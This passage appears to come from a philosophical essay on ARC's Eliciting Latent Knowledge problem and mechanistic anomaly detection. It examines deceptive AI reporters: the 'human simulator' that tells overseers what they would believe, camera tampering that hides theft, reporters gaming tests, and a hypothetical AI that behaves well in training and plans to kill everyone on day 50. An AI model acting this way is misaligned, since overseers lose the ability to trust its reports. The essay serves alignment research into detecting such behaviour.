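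Chirimuuta defends everyday talk of beliefs and reasons more strongly. She borrows Wilfrid Sellars's distinction between the space of causes, which science studies, and the space of reasons, in which people justify what they think and do, and argues that neither has authority over the other. If she is right, Anna really believes that it is raining, even if neuroscientists leave beliefs out of their theories. This defense probably doesn't extend to the predictor's knowledge, because nobody asks the predictor to justify its forecasts. A reporter could give justifications on its behalf, but the human simulator and the direct translator would give different ones, and we would again have to decide which reporter's answers to attribute to the predictor.

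Orlandi objects that a belief attribution must not only point to a causal complex but also distinguish believing that it is raining from hoping so. A similar distinction matters in the vault, because the system runs the predictor on many plans it will never carry out. When the predictor works through a plan in which a thief takes the diamond, it believes at most that the diamond would be gone if the system carried out the plan, not that the diamond is gone. How the system uses the forecast can settle this, without anyone having to choose a gloss.

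In an earlier book, Stephen Stich described everyday attributions of content as vague, sensitive to context and relative to the observer, partly because they depend on how similar the other person's beliefs are to ours. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that might make long-term forecasts using strange principles of sociology that never refer to what any individual wants or believes. On Stich's account, our attributions of content would fit such a predictor poorly, even if its forecasts were excellent.

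### A thousand ordinary runs and one with a picture

A very small predictor shows how much depends on the gloss. Let t be 1 if a plan allows a thief to take the diamond, and 0 otherwise. Let c be 1 if the plan puts a picture of the diamond over the lens, and 0 otherwise. The predictor has two inner states:

s1 = 1 − t

s2 = the larger of s1 and c

The predictor forecasts a video with a diamond in it whenever s2 is 1. Suppose it has learned from other footage how a picture placed in front of a lens changes what the camera records, but none of the 1,000 training runs in this vault includes that trick.

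| Runs | Diamond | Image of a diamond | s1 | s2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 in training | present | on camera | 1 | 1 |
| 100 in training | absent | off camera | 0 | 0 |
| 1 with tampering | absent | on camera | 0 | 1 |

A reporter that answers "Is the diamond there?" by reading s1 is right in all 1,000 training runs, and so is a reporter that reads s2. In the run with tampering, the s1 reporter outputs "no" and the s2 reporter outputs "yes".

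We can explain why without deciding what either state represents. If we keep the theft in the plan and add or remove the picture, s2 changes and s1 doesn't. If we leave out the picture and change whether the theft succeeds, both change. An experimenter could discover this by giving the predictor different plans, and Egan would put the result in the theory proper.

What we call the states, on the other hand, determines whether they are mistaken in the run with tampering:

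| State | Read as "the diamond is there" | Read as "the camera shows a diamond" |
|---|---|---|
| s1 = 0 | accurate | mistake |
| s2 = 1 | mistake | accurate |

For Egan, a state is accurate in a run when its normal conditions cause it. In the 900 runs where s2 was 1, the diamond was present and its image was on camera. Either the diamond's presence or its image could be the normal condition for s2 being 1, and s2 is mistaken in the tampering case only if we choose the diamond's presence.

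The owner can still find the diamond. Someone who wants to know where it is has a good reason to read s1, and that reason is a fact about the predictor. The value of s2 will not drop to 0 when the thief leaves, whatever the reader's purpose. Under the deflationary account, the owner in this case lacks only a label that is correct regardless of what anyone wants to know.

The predictor's surroundings matter as well. Suppose an identical predictor guards a glass stone in another city. *Review of Egan F. Deflating Mental Representation* discusses a similar case from Egan's book, in which a person on Earth has a physically identical twin on a planet where the lakes contain "twater," a different liquid that looks like water. Egan says that "water" and "twater" can pick out the same causal complex in the twins, just as 212°F and 100°C pick out the same temperature. The reviewer replies that the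 two temperature readings pick out the same property, but water and twater are different substances. The difference between diamond and glass matters to the owners, because "there is a diamond on the pedestal" is true in one city and false in the other, although the predictors are in the same state.

### What counts as normal

If the 1,000 training runs define "normal" for the ecological component, s1 and s2 each correlate perfectly with both the diamond and its image, so a theorist can't tell the two states apart from correlations alone. To distinguish them, we have to give the predictor an unusual plan or examine how it computes each state.

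We can usually ignore unusual circumstances for an edge filter, because nothing in its environment selects for scenes that fool it. But the vault's planner searches for plans whose videos look good, and a plan that tampers with the camera can produce a video that looks very good.

Some figures that Christiano and colleagues use for another purpose show how large the effect could be. Suppose a robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops it. The vault stops the robber in 1 percent of a range of plans and tampers with the camera in another 1 percent. In the rest, the theft is plain to see. A state like s2 then matches whether the diamond is there in 99 percent of the plans. But the diamond looks safe in only 2 percent of the plans, and in half of those it is gone. Suppose a plan also has an innocent-looking feature X, such as repeatedly reading the same location in memory, which can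 corrupt nearby memory and eventually the camera feed. Plans with X have a 49 percent chance of tampering and a 1 percent chance of a successful defense. When the diamond looks safe under one of these plans, it is there only about one time in fifty.

If we counted tampering as normal and tested the predictor on every trick we know, we could separate s1 from s2 in the small example, but s1 still follows the diamond only in some range of circumstances. If the predictor handles theft through an air duct in a different part of its network, s1 may stay at 1 when the diamond is stolen that way. The worst-case requirement covers plans that nobody has thought of, so correlations from familiar circumstances can't show that a reporter meets it.

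### A predictor without s1

Another predictor might make the same forecasts without computing s1. Suppose it matches each plan to one of four stored types, with one unit for each:

| Active unit | Theft | Picture over the lens | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | no | diamond |
| B | yes | no | empty pedestal |
| C | no | yes | diamond |
| D | yes | yes | diamond |

The diamond is gone exactly when B or D is active, so an observer can easily decode whether it is there. But no part of the predictor treats B and D alike. Its later stages respond to A, C and D in one way and to B in another.

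Egan allows a pattern of activity spread across many units to be a vehicle, provided that the pattern has the right kind of causal role. But "B or D" has no such role in forecasting videos. Against Mace and Roskies, Egan could say that how researchers find a vehicle doesn't determine what makes it one. That answer is less help with this predictor, because our interest in the diamond is the only reason to group the two units and count "B or D" as a single state.

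Surprisingly, the predictor fails one of ARC's own criteria for knowing that the diamond is gone. The criterion requires the forecast to score much better in the real world than it would if the diamond were still there. In the run with tampering, the forecast is a video of a diamond. The camera would also have shown a diamond if the diamond had still been there, so the forecast would have scored just as well. The predictor with a separate s1 fails too, because s1 makes no difference to the video once the picture is up.

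Both predictors pass if we ask about the picture instead. Without the picture, the camera would have shown an empty pedestal, and the forecast would have been badly wrong. Failing one criterion isn't decisive. Christiano and colleagues say it would be enough for people to learn whether the video shows what is really happening in the room. The forecasts give us better grounds for saying that the predictor knows about the camera than that it knows about the diamond.

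With only four units, anyone can write down "B or D." In a large network, the corresponding rule might be extremely long. Christiano and colleagues regard such cases as the hardest, especially when the rule is more complex than the predictor. A reporter could then supply the structure that people were looking for in the predictor. With enough computation, it could work out from the plan where the diamond will be, so its correct answer would not be evidence of what the predictor knew.

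### Choosing the gloss before or after the model

If knowledge is relative to a gloss, the worst-case requirement has to mention one. Let M be any predictor that training could plausibly produce, x a run and q a question. Write R(M, x, q) for the reporter's answer and K(M, x, q; g) for the answer that M knows under gloss g, if it knows one. We might require that

for every M there is a gloss g such that, for every x and q where M knows an answer, R(M, x, q) = K(M, x, q; g).

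This requirement is far too easy to satisfy. In the run with tampering, the human simulator answers "yes, the diamond is there." Afterwards, we can choose a gloss on which s2 means that the diamond is there. The gloss fits all 1,000 training runs. It implies that the predictor has a mistaken belief about the diamond and that the human simulator has honestly reported that belief. Almost any reporter that did well in training could pass in this way, including the human simulator, which the requirement was meant to exclude.

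To prevent this, we could require a single rule G that takes a model and its surroundings and gives a gloss:

there is a rule G such that, for every M, x and q where M knows an answer, R(M, x, q) = K(M, x, q; G(M)).

As stated, this requirement is no stricter, because someone could wait until all the models and reporters existed, choose a convenient gloss for each model, and call the whole collection G. It becomes stricter only if people have to write G down before they see any of the models or reporters.

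But then the rule has to work for mechanisms that nobody has yet described. Christiano and colleagues reached the same difficulty without discussing glosses. They compare it to a case in which aliens who are simulating our universe send us the simulation's code and a program that turns it into video. We might quickly recognize which parts of the code correspond to people and tables, and the match might "click into place." But they want to go beyond "maybe" and describe how people "would recognize that a correspondence is actually correct" for any Bayes net.

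Egan's account suggests why a match could fit well and still not settle the matter. A match that fits thousands of observations is strong evidence about how the code correlates with things we know, but another match might fit them equally well, as can happen in some trained networks. Labels can also mislead. Christiano and colleagues consider having people adopt whatever Bayes net predicts best, and warn that the search might discard a familiar node such as "diamond." They think it could be worse if the search kept the node but changed its meaning, because people might not notice.

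One of their ideas for catching bad reporters is an example of what a rule written in advance could include. The predictor forecasts that half of the plans with feature X will look safe, nearly always because of tampering, but a person who doesn't understand X thinks tampering and a successful defense are equally likely explanations. The human simulator combines the predictor's forecast with the person's explanations, so it reports tampering in about 25 percent of all plans with X and a safe diamond in about 25 percent, but almost never both, because either one is enough to explain the video. If the two were independent, they would occur together in about 6 percent of the plans.

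The direct translator reports the predictor's figures of 49 percent and 1 percent, and the two occur together about as often as expected by chance. Trainers could therefore penalize reporters whose answers exclude each other so strongly, and they could write the test down before seeing the model.

But Christiano and colleagues sketch how a reporter might pass the test by working out which correlations the trainers were looking for and adjusting its answers. The test rules out some glosses in advance, which is progress, but more than one remains.

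### Whether the question settles the purpose

An obvious reply is that the owner has already chosen the purpose by asking whether the diamond is on its pedestal, so the gloss should be about the diamond. ARC's researchers can make this reply with some confidence because they set borderline cases aside and consider only questions that people already understand and that have clear answers.

The reply works very well for the predictor with s1. Given the question, we look for something that tracks the diamond, and we can see from the predictor's structure that s1 does and s2 doesn't. The question also gives us a reason to group B with D in the other predictor. We can no longer let the human simulator pass by choosing a gloss after the fact, because s2 is a poor guide for anyone looking for the diamond.

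Some researchers working on ELK have hoped that a general theory of truth could settle the matter without relying on anyone's purpose. They borrow from philosophy the *radical interpreter*, an imaginary being who knows all the relevant facts about the world and has to work out from them what someone's words or beliefs mean. In the vault case, this interpreter would know that the diamond was gone and see that s1 had changed and s2 hadn't.

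The difficulty is how to describe the facts the interpreter knows. If they are the positions of atoms, the interpreter still needs a rule for finding diamonds among them. If they already include "the diamond is gone," someone has given the interpreter the owner's way of describing the world. A more realistic interpreter could compare the predictor's beliefs only with its own. But the owner is an interpreter of this kind and has been fooled by the picture, so checking the predictor against the owner's beliefs would favor the human simulator.

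Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge offers a test that looks more objective. Roughly, a person knows something if it is true, they believe it, they would not believe it if it were false, and they would still believe it if it were true in slightly different circumstances. In our example, s1 tracks the diamond in this way and s2 doesn't, because s2 stays at 1 when a thief puts up a picture. But we can't apply the test until we have settled what the predictor believes. We also have to decide which circumstances to consider, which is the problem of normal circumstances again.

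The owner wants to know where the diamond is, but the reporter is only required to say what the predictor knows, which may not include that. Suppose a third predictor saves time by checking for a picture first. If it finds one, it forecasts a diamond without working out whether the theft succeeds. The plan still contains every command that lets the thief in, so a reporter with enough computing power could work out that the diamond will be gone. That answer would be true and useful even though the predictor didn't know it.

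Here the theory proper is enough to show that the predictor lacks the knowledge, because nothing it computes distinguishes a successful theft from a failed one. With units B and D, something does, and a reporter needs only one short step to find it. Between these two cases are predictors whose states contain the answer only for a reporter that does a million or a billion steps of its own. ARC requires the finished system to run in about the same time as the original model, which limits the reporter's work. But that limit is there to keep the system practical to run, and a faster computer wouldn't change what the predictor knows. To use the limit as a test of knowledge, someone would have to decide how much work a reporter may do before it is finding the answer for itself, and the owner's question about the diamond doesn't settle that.

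## Clear and unclear cases: the Game of Life and a diamond replaced atom by atom

If the choice of gloss can change what a predictor counts as knowing, we could judge the reporter only on questions where the choice makes no difference. ARC's researchers already restrict their problem in a similar way, but they do so to avoid arguments about borderline cases, not because of any view about content.

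### What counts as a failure

In ARC's game, the breaker wins by describing a model that gives a bad answer despite knowing better. Christiano and colleagues split this into three conditions:

- The model understands the question. It is enough if the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what their words mean.
- The answer is unambiguously wrong. This usually means that the question is about something concrete that people easily understand, and that the situation is a central example of, say, tampering.
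- The model knows that the answer is wrong. This is most likely when the model correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while denying that the event happened.

Christiano and colleagues call the problem, restricted to clear cases, the "narrow" version of ELK. A theft that relies on physics no person understands still counts as a clear case, as long as anyone could understand that the diamond isn't in the room. The reporter doesn't have to explain events that people have no way to ask about. Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that solving the narrow version is enough for safety. They argue that if the world is going well, it is clear whether people are alive and healthy, so if this becomes unclear, something has already gone wrong.

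The condition that the answer is wrong is about the vault, while the condition that the model knows this is about the model and relies on the disputed notion of knowledge. Suppose a plan quickly swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, and the predictor forecasts a video showing a diamond. Christiano and colleagues think the predictor very likely understands that the diamond is gone. But a good enough fake raises the same problem as the picture over the lens, because the video would look the same if the real diamond were still there.

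Their verdict is plausible because of how the predictor arrives at its forecast. If we changed the plan so that the fake was green, the predictor would forecast a green stone, so something inside it must keep track of the fake. Egan would put that tracking in the theory proper. A person who knew about the fake would immediately conclude that the real diamond was somewhere else, but a predictor that only has to forecast the picture may not need that conclusion.

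This gap remains even if the model understands the question. A model that can predict how people would explain "still in the room" has learned how people talk, and the human simulator depends on the same ability. We still need to know how the states that forecast the stone's color relate to what people mean by "the diamond." Christiano and colleagues admit in a footnote that they can't specify the functions that would translate one picture into the other, or say "even why we should expect them to exist."

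They continue because a single case can refute a training method, as long as everyone can see what the direct translator should answer. If a method solved all such cases, they say, they could then look for cases where the right answer was less clear. Their most precise clear case is set in an artificial world.

### A world of live and dead cells

The mathematician John Conway devised the Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. Each cell has eight neighbors, including the diagonal ones. At every step, a live cell with two or three live neighbors stays alive, and a dead cell with exactly three live neighbors comes alive. All other cells die or stay dead.

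The best-known moving pattern is the *glider*, which has five live cells. The table shows a glider over four steps in empty space, giving each live cell's column and then its row, with rows numbered downward.

| Step | Live cells |
|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1), (3, 2), (1, 3), (2, 3), (3, 3) |
| 1 | (1, 2), (3, 2), (2, 3), (3, 3), (2, 4) |
| 2 | (3, 2), (1, 3), (3, 3), (2, 4), (3, 4) |
| 3 | (2, 2), (3, 3), (4, 3), (2, 4), (3, 4) |
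| 4 | (3, 2), (4, 3), (2, 4), (3, 4), (4, 4) |

At the first step, for instance, cell (2, 1) dies because (3, 2) is its only live neighbor, and cell (1, 2) comes alive because it has three, at (2, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 3). At step 4 the original shape returns, one column to the right and one row down. In 200 steps the glider repeats this 50 times, so it moves 50 cells right and 50 down.

In an appendix to ARC's report, this grid is the whole physical world. The people who live there see only the total number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they explain the totals with a short list of objects. One of these, which they call D, is the glider. It has size 5 and moves diagonally, so if a D is at (4, 10) at step 30, they expect it to be at (5, 11) at step 34.

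The predictor has learned the rules for cells. It keeps a large set of possible histories of the grid, each with a probability. It discards the histories that conflict with the observed totals and rescales the rest so that their probabilities add up to 1. Suppose only two histories survive, with probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01. Rescaling turns these into 0.75 and 0.25. If cell (50, 23) is alive at step 58 in the first history and dead in the second, the predictor gives a probability of 0.75 that the cell is alive at that step.

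This answer follows almost entirely from mathematics. A variable in the predictor is connected to cell (50, 23), rather than to its mirror image, by its correlation with that cell. The rules alone can't make this connection, because a whole history flipped from left to right still obeys them. Egan counts correlations of this kind as part of the theory. Since the predictor has one variable per cell, and the variables all change by the same rule as the cells, it is hard to think of a sensible gloss that would give a different answer.

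### One glider or two

ARC's direct translator answers questions about objects with a function that maps each object's name to a pattern of cells. For D, the function returns the glider. The translator then adds up the probabilities of all histories in which that pattern appears at the place and time in question. Given the function, "there is a D at (5, 11) at step 34" follows as directly as "this cell is alive."

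But someone has to write the function, which Christiano and colleagues can do because they see the grid from outside. The people in their example, however, know a D only as a five that drifts diagonally. They also have a category called "Active," a catch-all for confusing regions that grow and shrink and that become "Stable" on 10 percent of steps. The Game of Life is deterministic, so the 10 percent reflects what these people don't know about the cells. It is hard to see which pattern of cells the function should return for "Active," so the narrow version would have to leave out some questions even in this very tidy world.

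To say that one glider crossed the grid, we also need an account of what makes it the same glider from one step to the next. In *Ontology in the Game of Life*, Steinhart (2012) tries a series of definitions without taking a side on whether gliders really exist. The first is five points in the right arrangement, and the next requires those points to be alive. A glider lasts longer than an instant, so Steinhart then links snapshots into a chain. Each snapshot has to come one step after the previous one and result from it by the rules, since otherwise a chain could join snapshots from anywhere in space and time. The chain also has to repeat the glider's cycle of four shapes, which excludes things that change in no regular way.

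The predictor's histories determine whether each of these definitions applies, but not which one we need. Suppose a machine built from live cells sits in the middle of the grid, absorbs the glider, and later sends out another along the same line. If a single glider has to go through its cycle without a break, two gliders each made half the trip. If the glider that arrives only has to result, by the rules, from the one that set out, one glider crossed.

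*The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* offers a possible test because it distinguishes disturbances that destroy a glider from those that don't. If a glider remains the same one until something destroys it, there were two gliders. But an engineer who uses gliders to carry signals might reasonably say that one signal crossed the grid, however many gliders carried it. We might also distinguish the cases by the predictor's reasons for expecting a glider to arrive, but that changes the question from what happened to why the predictor expects a glider.

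The philosopher Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) offers a possible objective test of which descriptions count. It treats a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the "bit map," which lists every dot. One example is a picture of 900 dots showing five black bars with some stray dots. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, but "ten black, ten white, and so on, with these exceptions" takes far fewer. The glider passes this test easily. A record of a 60-by-60 window over 200 steps takes 720,000 bits, and we can replace it with the rules and the glider's starting position.

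This excludes many arbitrary descriptions, but for the machine it allows both "one signal" and "two gliders," since either can shorten the record. Dennett accepts this plurality. Creatures with other senses or interests might notice patterns that we miss, and those patterns would already have been there. He also notes that we often copy a picture without its stray dots because only the bars matter to us.

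Millhouse (2021) proposes a more demanding test, on which a system is a good instance of a pattern if a short program can compute the interpretation. One advantage for ELK is that researchers could adopt this test before seeing any model. But ARC's analysis of the Game of Life suggests that the test could favor the wrong reporter. The direct translator has to store every cell of every object, so its length grows in proportion to their size. The human simulator needs only the rules for how objects behave, and the length of these rules grows more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the human simulator may be the shorter program.

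### Fakes, copies and slow replacement

Christiano and colleagues give a central example of an undetectable robbery, in which a thief quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off with the original. In their borderline example, a thief replaces the diamond's atoms with new carbon atoms, one by one, over many years. A one-carat diamond has about 10²² atoms, so doing this in 30 years would take around ten trillion swaps a second. Nobody will do this, but the example is still a good test because no single swap removes the diamond from the room.

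Someone who asks whether the diamond is still there might mean at least three things:

| What happens | The stone the owner bought | A diamond of that size and cut | The same carbon atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | yes | yes | yes |
| A quick swap for a glass fake | no | no | no |
| A quick swap for an equally good diamond | no | yes | no |
| A swap atom by atom over many years | probably yes | yes | no |

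The "probably" is there because people usually count a gradually repaired thing as the same thing, but might change their minds if the thief reassembled the old atoms somewhere else. An insurer might care only about having a diamond of that size and cut, while the owner of a stone from a famous crown would want that particular stone.

All three readings agree when nothing happens and when the thief leaves a glass fake, so the narrow version covers these two cases. But which cases are clear depends on which readings we allow. Hardly any diamond owners care about particular carbon atoms, and if we leave out the reading that tracks them, the slow swap is much closer to a clear case in which the diamond is still there. If we add the reading "something that looks like the diamond on camera," the glass fake becomes a borderline case. That reading is a bad one for the owner's question because the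 owner wants a diamond and not a picture of one, but a vault technician testing the camera might want exactly that reading.

A case can also be unclear because people's concepts fit the world badly. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, and an AI that knows about viruses. After ten guests fall ill at a party, these people ask the AI whether there was miasma. Christiano and colleagues think the AI should say yes, because something real causes the outbreaks that people explain by miasma. But they think it should say no if a terrorist had poisoned everyone on the guest list.

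They wouldn't count a wrong answer here as a convincing failure, because the idea of miasma isn't rich enough for people to make unambiguous statements with it. That is reasonable, but the people in the example may think their question is clear. Because we know about viruses, we can tell that it isn't, and a very capable predictor might detect similar problems in some of our questions.

### Whether a concept needs a true boundary

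Researchers who responded to ARC's report examined what a method for building reporters would have to assume. They used the term *automated ontology identification* for the task of having a program find the parts of a predictor that correspond to a human concept, using only a limited set of cases that people can label. They required the method to guarantee safety, meaning that the reporter never answers "yes" when the true answer is "no," though it may answer "no" when the true answer is "yes." They also required it to guarantee generalization, meaning that the reporter answers "yes" in at least one case outside the labeled set.

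Together, the guarantees have a surprising consequence. Call the labeled set E₀. The reporter says "yes" to some new case, and the safety guarantee means that this answer is right, so we can add the case to the labels and get a larger set, E₁. Running the method again gives E₂, and so on:

E₀ ⊂ E₁ ⊂ E₂ ⊂ …

If we can always find a predictor whose computations are useful for the next round, this process can stop only when it has answered every case correctly. The researchers found this impossible to believe, because people decide how a concept applies to strange new cases partly by asking what they want to use it for, and the labels contain no information about that purpose.

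In the discussion that followed, they described a plan that turns something into its mirror image, molecule by molecule. A mirrored diamond would be as good as the original. A mirrored dog would seem healthy and then starve, because it couldn't digest ordinary food. A reporter that had learned "healthy" from ordinary dogs would have to infer that mirroring a dog affects its health, although moving or turning it doesn't. They suspected that no method could provide both guarantees from easy cases alone, but they didn't prove it.

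Some critics objected that repetition can't produce information that wasn't in the original labels, and that small risks of error add up. If each round has an independent 99 percent chance of being correct, the chance that 100 rounds are all correct is about 37 percent. The rounds might also add only trivial variations on old cases, such as the same plan followed by one more second of inactivity, and never reach the hard cases.

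Another reply, more relevant to the narrow version, is that the question does not have a true answer in every case. Assuming that it does treats our idea of a diamond as if someone had already settled how it applies to every possible arrangement of atoms. If the reporter may answer "ambiguous," it has to recognize the easy cases, solve some hard cases that have clear answers, and answer "ambiguous" for the rest. A planner that accepts only plans with a "yes" could still protect the diamond, but it would have to avoid plans that take it apart and rebuild it.

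Proponents of the original argument responded to doubts about a true boundary by asking what a safety guarantee could be about if there is no fact about whether the diamond is there. It could be about the cases that do have an answer, so safety requires some clear cases but not a boundary that sorts all of them. For example, a guarantee that the reporter never outputs "yes" when the diamond is clearly gone makes sense even if nobody can classify the slow swap.

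They also argued that a reporter has to understand people's values to know where a concept stops applying, and this point is harder to answer. Someone who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would call the mirrored dog a clear case of health. A cautious reporter could say "ambiguous" whenever anything unusual happened, but one that always said "ambiguous" would be safe but useless. To require more of a reporter, someone has to specify cases in which "ambiguous" is the wrong answer.

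### Agreement about the vault and about the predictor

We can now write the restricted requirement more exactly. Let S be a set of glosses that people accept before they see any model, and let K(M, x, q; g) again be the answer that model M knows to question q on run x under gloss g. The requirement is that

if K(M, x, q; g) = A for every g in S, then the reporter must answer A.

The reporter may say "ambiguous" wherever the glosses disagree. Some philosophers treat vague words the same way. They count "this is a heap" as true only if it is true on every acceptable way of drawing the line between heaps and smaller piles.

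This improves on choosing a gloss after the fact, because a single favorable gloss is no longer enough for the human simulator to pass. It works for the Game of Life when the question is about a cell. It also works for the vault predictor with a separate state for whether the theft succeeds, provided that S contains only glosses that suit the owner's question.

The predictor with four stored types of plan is a harder case. The diamond is gone whenever unit B or unit D is active, but nothing in the predictor treats those two units alike. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and covers the lens with a picture of it, so that unit D is active. Whether the predictor knows that the diamond is gone depends on which of two sensible glosses we use. It knows under a gloss that groups B with D because the owner wants to know about the diamond, but not under one that accepts only groupings the predictor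 itself uses.

Anyone who understood the plan would be sure about the theft. The only doubt is about what the predictor knows, and restricting the questions to clear facts about the vault doesn't remove it. If we also restrict the requirement to cases where every gloss in S agrees about what the predictor knows, it doesn't cover this robbery, and a reporter that said "yes, the diamond is there" would not violate it. This gap is serious because the requirement is meant for the worst case. We could close it by excluding the second gloss from S, but then we would be relying on the owner's purpose again.

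So people have to decide which glosses count, within limits set by the correlations, the mechanism and the owner's question. We have not settled how much structure of its own a predictor needs before we credit it with an answer. People can decide this by judgment, but they could sensibly disagree.

When it is unclear whether an object is still the same one, Christiano and colleagues suggest asking instead whether it looks the same for the normal reason. Suppose someone replaces a chair piece by piece between 7:05 and 7:06. We may not know whether to call it the same chair, but it would be plainly wrong to say that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it. Similarly, in the slow swap, the stone on the pedestal looks the same only because a thief keeps putting in matching atoms. A glider also changes all its material, and after eight steps none of its original five cells is alive,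 but that is how gliders normally persist. So an owner who asks whether the diamond still looks the same for the normal reason can get a clear "no," even if nobody can say whether it is the same diamond.

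## The camera and the pressure plate: asking for the usual reason instead of the known fact

An owner can ask whether the diamond looks the same for the normal reason without settling what the predictor knows. ARC has tried to turn this question into *mechanistic anomaly detection*, a general method for detecting familiar outputs produced by an unfamiliar mechanism. Like explanation-based knowledge, the method relies on whatever explains the model's predictions, but it doesn't require identifying which fact the model knows.

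Researchers would first collect runs in which the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault. They would then look for an explanation of why the predictor so often forecasts a picture of a diamond in these runs. When the predictor forecasts a diamond for a new plan, they would check whether the same explanation applies to that forecast. If it doesn't, the system would reject the plan or ask a person to investigate.

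We can apply this check to the small predictor from the vault, which forecasts a diamond whenever its state s2 is 1. In the 900 training runs with a diamond on camera, s2 was 1 because s1 was 1, which explains all 900 forecasts. In the run with tampering, s2 is 1 even though s1 is 0. The explanation doesn't cover this run, so the check raises an alarm. It would do so even if nobody had ever connected s1 with the diamond.

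The check also works on the predictor with four stored types of plan, where it was doubtful whether the predictor knew about the theft. In training, its forecasts of a diamond always came from unit A. A theft hidden by a picture activates unit D instead, which sets off the alarm whether or not "B or D" counts as a state of the predictor. However, the alarm also goes off for unit C, which stands for plans that put up a picture and leave the diamond alone. The alarm therefore shows only that something is unusual, and the owner still has to find out what.

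### What ARC counts as an explanation

The strictest explanation of a network's behavior would be a proof. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* objects that a proof must allow for every way the parts of a network could interact, including ways that make no difference to the behavior. ARC therefore wants *heuristic explanations*, which give a best guess on the assumption that there is no structure except what someone has pointed out. For example, nobody has proved how often 0 appears among the digits of π, but if we treat the digits as random, our best guess is one time in ten. We would revise that guess if somebody found a pattern.

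ARC measures the quality of an explanation in bits, where one bit is the surprise of calling a fair coin toss correctly:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains once we have it.

The worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. Its wiring looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of input values.

| What someone has noticed | Explanation | Remaining | Total bits |
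|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, how the NOT gates in the two halves correspond | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, so once we notice that the last gate is an OR, each of the 256 results carries only log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415, bits of surprise. Once we notice all the patterns, we see that one half of the circuit computes the negation of the other. One half is therefore always TRUE, so the OR gate always outputs TRUE and no surprise remains.

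Such an explanation doesn't need a gloss, because the totals would stay the same if we swapped the labels TRUE and FALSE. People don't need to be able to read it, either. ARC hopes gradient descent can find an explanation while training the model.

To test a new plan, researchers would use the explanation to estimate how likely the predictor is to forecast a diamond. If the estimate is low and the predictor forecasts a diamond anyway, something the explanation leaves out must be responsible.

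### Three ways for a diamond to look safe

The training runs may include tampering that nobody noticed. A full explanation of the forecasts would then include tampering as one of the mechanisms, and a new case of tampering would seem normal. Christiano's 2022 post deals with this by considering every part of the explanation that might be the complete set of good reasons.

Suppose that the predictor's forecasts of a safe diamond have three separate reasons. In a share of 0.70, nobody tries to steal the diamond. In 0.2995, a clever defense stops a thief, and in 0.0005, somebody tampers with the camera. The researchers choose a tolerance ε, which should be larger than the share of forecasts with bad reasons. They call a set S of reasons *plausibly good* if the shares of its members satisfy

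Σ pₖ ≥ 1 − ε, summing over the reasons k in S.

For a new plan x, they work out how much of the forecast each plausibly good set explains, and take the minimum:

m(x) = the smallest share of the forecast on x that any plausibly good S explains.

If the minimum is low, the good reasons may not include whatever produced this forecast, and the method flags the plan.

| Tolerance ε | Share a set must reach | Plausibly good sets | What the method flags |
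|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | no theft + defense; all three | tampering |
| 0.0001 | 0.9999 | all three | nothing |
| 0.35 | 0.65 | no theft; no theft + defense; no theft + tampering; all three | tampering and defense |

With a tolerance of 0.001, "no theft" and "defense" form a plausibly good set, because they add up to 0.9995. That set explains none of a forecast due to tampering, so the forecast's minimum is 0 and the method flags it. The defense belongs to both plausibly good sets (this one and the full set), so a forecast due to it has a minimum of 1 and passes. With a tolerance of 0.0001, 0.9995 is too small, so only the full set qualifies and tampering passes too. With a tolerance of 0.35, "no theft" qualifies alone, so the method flags a successful defense as well as tampering.

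When the reasons are separate, as they are here, we can leave out reason k and still have a plausibly good set exactly when pₖ ≤ ε. So the method flags every reason whose share of the training forecasts is no larger than the tolerance. It catches tampering only because tampering was rare. If the defense had a share of only 0.0003, any tolerance large enough to catch tampering would flag the defense too.

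A forecast will often have mixed causes. If the defense accounts for 60 percent of a forecast and tampering for 40 percent, the minimum at a tolerance of 0.001 is 0.6, and somebody has to decide whether that is high enough.

### What people still have to choose

Any tolerance from 0.0005 up to just under 0.2995 gives the owner the right result in this example, so the researchers don't have to choose it precisely. But they must believe that tampering is rarer in the training runs than anything they want to allow. To judge this, they need to know which reasons are bad, and they can't learn that from the predictor.

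The training set also depends on a purpose. Mark Xu, who developed the method with Christiano, told Filan in a 2023 interview that he wants to assume a clean set, in which the AI never does anything bad. For the vault, people would exclude runs with glass fakes or pictures over the lens, because they want to protect a diamond. A technician who only wanted the camera to show a diamond could leave these runs in, and the same procedure would then treat them as normal. So the owner's gloss affects the result through the choice of runs, even though nobody has applied that gloss to any of the predictor's states.

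This dependence is much milder than the one that threatened the worst-case requirement, because people can assemble the runs and set the tolerance before they see how the predictor works.

Deciding in advance what counts as one reason is harder. Christiano wants researchers to select mechanisms from an explanation as they might select terms from a sum, and he warns against letting them accept or reject individual cases. If they could, they could always accept the whole training set and reject only the new case, and the method would flag every new case.

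But a fixed list of mechanisms can still be fine or coarse. If we split the defense into 1,000 equally common types, each has a share of 0.0002995, and with a tolerance of 0.001 the method flags every successful defense. If we combine the defense with tampering as "somebody intervened," the combined share is 0.30, and tampering passes. Christiano gives the extreme example of a billion equally important kinds of object permanence and a tolerance of one in a billion. He expects such false alarms to be manageable, because researchers can lower the tolerance or have the AI propose plans whose reasons are closer to the usual mix.

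In the three-range circuit, the motor was our reason for grouping the voltages one way. Xu looks for a similar reason in how the AI works. He imagines an AI that checks the date each day and plans to kill everyone on day 50, though its training covers only the first 40 days. Any explanation of its good behavior has to include the fact that the check always gives the same result. On day 50 the result changes, so the method raises an alarm even if the researchers don't know what the AI is about to do. But a harmless AI that reads the date could also set off the alarm on the first day of a new year.

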